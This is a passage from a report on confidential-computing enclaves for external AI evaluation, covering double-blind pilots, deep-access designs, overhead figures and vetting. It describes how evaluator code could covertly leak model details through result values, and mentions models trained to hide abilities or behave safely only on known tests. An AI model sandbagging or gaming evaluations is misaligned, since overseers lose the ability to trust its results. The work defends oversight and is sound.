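OpenMined tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* calls it the first practical test of enclaves on NVIDIA's H100 chips for AI evaluation across two organisations. Neither side had secrets at stake, since Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute used five entries from a public biology dataset. Once the model and data were in the enclave, the evaluation took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The trial showed that each side could approve or refuse the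 other's calculations.

Google DeepMind announced pilots of double-blind evaluations on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the MLCommons consortium. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

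Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies themselves, so they received text, as they would from an ordinary API. Trask and colleagues don't report any test that used log-probabilities.

The AVERI pilot also required more trust in Google than the full design would. Some of Google's code for running the model used proprietary functions, so AVERI couldn't check all of it. Outsiders couldn't rebuild exact copies of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and Google owned the cloud. AVERI therefore relied partly on the company it wanted to hide its questions from, though it knew about the unchecked code and accepted the arrangement.

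The model ran on a single H100. Larger models need many chips, and Trask and colleagues leave multi-machine enclaves to future work.

### A design for deeper access

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a system that would let evaluators study a model's inner workings. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) explains that the evaluator's code could record activations, alter them or calculate gradients inside an enclave, while other software restricted and monitored what left it. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, whose enclave platform Pour Demain used.

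*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes an architecture with three parts:

- Confidential computing protects the model while the evaluation runs.
- An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the evaluator's code signals from inside the model without revealing its raw parameters.
- A "governed egress pipeline" controls the results that leave, which limits how much anyone can extract.

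The paper presents a formal threat model and claims to bound the risk of extraction, not eliminate it. It also describes three ways to set up the system, each dividing trust differently. It describes confidential computing as ready for use but says the interface still needs to be built and tested. The complete architecture was therefore still a design that had not been proved on a frontier model.

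Log-probability signals can't be cleanly separated from model parameters. Giving the evaluator's code full distributions in effect gives it a transformed copy of the last layer, because the last-layer attack can recover one from them. The developer therefore has to protect the layer by controlling which results leave the security boundary.

Pour Demain has measured how much similar tools slow down a very large model. It ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips with vllm-lens, UK AISI's tool for reading activations. The table gives McCann-Sayles and Verma's breakdown. The times apparently come from a different model, and the last column gives GLM-5.1's slowdown.

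| Set-up | Without confidential computing | With it | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Instruction replay off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Instruction replay off, vllm-lens on | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

vLLM normally saves time by recording the instructions for generating one token and replaying them for the next. This shortcut doesn't work with vllm-lens, so the CPU has to send the GPU hundreds of separate instructions for every token, over a link that confidential computing encrypts. That link accounts for most of the slowdown.

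The percentages don't include the slowdown from switching off the replay. Reading activations inside an enclave took 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long as ordinary serving outside one (0.445 seconds).

Log-probabilities should add much less overhead, because vLLM can return them without vllm-lens. The slowdown would probably be closer to the first row if the code calculates its statistics on the GPU. Moving full distributions to the CPU would add to it, since a 500-token reply with a vocabulary of 100,000 produces about 200 megabytes of data at 32-bit precision. None of these experiments measured that case.

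### What a result can carry out

Limiting the size of the results can protect the last layer. In the model from the query-budget example, that layer has about 410 million weights, or 6.6 billion bits at 16-bit precision. A four-digit test score carries about 13 bits, so an evaluator would need roughly half a billion scores to secretly export the layer.

The same limit does not protect the hidden dimension, h. An evaluator's code could collect a few thousand distributions inside the enclave, calculate that h is 4,096, and report an "accuracy" of 40.96%. Finding h from outside the enclave took millions of individual log-probabilities, but code running inside needs to output only the result.

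Restricting which functions the hidden code can use may not prevent this. Trask and colleagues would allow evaluators only functions that neither leak the developer's secrets nor use the network, but code can compute a matrix's rank with additions and multiplications, which legitimate tests also need. The developer should therefore insist on reading all the code that produces any number leaving the boundary, though the evaluator can still keep the test questions secret.

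Visible code doesn't prevent every leak, because the evaluator still chooses the inputs. A program that reports the average log-probability of a set of texts will reveal a single value if the set contains only one short text. The query budget from graded access would still be useful, as would a minimum number of texts per result.

### Whether the right model ran

An attestation can prove that the agreed software ran, but the evaluator also needs to know that it ran on the right weights, because the developer could load an older or safer version. To rule this out, the enclave could publish a hash of the weights it loaded, and someone would then have to compare it with a hash of the weights that customers use.

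*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry that would let users check that the model they are using has passed a benchmark. The enclave would run the benchmark and publish a signed result. The check works only if the public service also runs in an enclave or proves in some other way which weights it uses. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for running AI services with confidential computing, to protect customers' data, the model or both. A service built that way could supply this proof. Without it, outsiders would have to rely on tests of model identity.

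### Keeping the questions secret

Developers have a legitimate interest in knowing what an evaluator's code does, but they could misuse the test questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could train its model to hide its abilities on particular tests, or to behave safely only on those tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' independence and results are hard to trust if the evaluators have no privacy.

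Questions that reach a developer's logs might also end up in a later training set accidentally. Google previously relied on contracts and systems that kept no logs. Enclaves let the evaluator check part of what it would otherwise have to take on trust, though the check was incomplete in the AVERI pilot.

### Slower research

Researchers often decide on the next test after seeing the last result, but in an enclave, new code needs approval from both sides. A mock model can help them find bugs in the code, but it can't show how the real model behaves. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review now delay these evaluations more than computing does.

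Evaluators could avoid some of the delay by asking the developer to approve a whole search once instead of approving each step. For example, an investigator model could try thousands of prompts inside the enclave and return only the few most likely to trigger a harmful reply. This approach suits automated searches much better than open-ended research, in which people don't yet know what they are looking for.

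*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges some trade-offs between scrutiny, security and efficiency. It also notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that exist.

### Vetting, contracts and on-site work

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends enclaves along with other safeguards. The report, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had support from Google. It rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. It groups logits with text and the chain of thought under "Query and Inference". The table shows the ratings for that category and some of the safeguards.

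| Risk | Rating | Technical safeguards | Procedures and contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | High | Isolated environments for further training | Time-limited testing, rules for disclosing flaws |
| Theft of the model, including distillation | Medium | Enclaves, no way to export data | Staff screening, session logs, destruction of data |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Access based on clearance | Vetting, a deadline for reporting dangerous abilities |
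| Stolen credentials | Medium | Multifactor login, hardware keys | Security assessment before access, notice of breaches |
| Access that continues after the project | Medium | Automatic expiry | Checks when the project ends |
| Learning how to build a similar model | Low | API functions limited to the agreed test | Review of query patterns, ban on saving outputs for distillation |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Enclaves, tools that prevent data loss | Security training, notice of incidents |

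The matrix gives one set of ratings for the whole category, so it can't show how much risk logits add beyond text alone. The "high" rating for jailbreaks reflects what people can do without logits, by sending prompts and studying refusals. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and list this category among the least risky overall. They also place logits at the second of three access levels. They adapted these levels from Charnock and colleagues, who reserve full logits for the third.

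Session logs may also record the secret test questions, so the developer and evaluator could agree to log only how much data leaves the boundary, or to give the full logs to someone they both trust.

*TRUCE* (2024) describes a related option, in which a trusted third party runs the whole test on its own computers. This avoids some of the technical difficulty of an enclave, but both sides must trust the third party with their secrets, and the developer must let its weights leave its own systems. Hurel and colleagues illustrate the risk with Meta's LLaMA model, whose full weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent soon after Meta sent the model to approved researchers in February 2023.

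On-site work keeps the weights on the developer's systems. A vetted evaluator embedded in the developer's offices could use its computers to study full distributions on screen and change a test within minutes, with no means of copying files out. The evaluator could still remember a number as short as h, so the developer would have to rely on a confidentiality agreement to protect it. The evaluator would also have to trust the developer not to keep the questions. That may be acceptable for exploratory research, where the questions change every day, but it is a serious drawback for a private benchmark that the evaluator wants to reuse on the next model.
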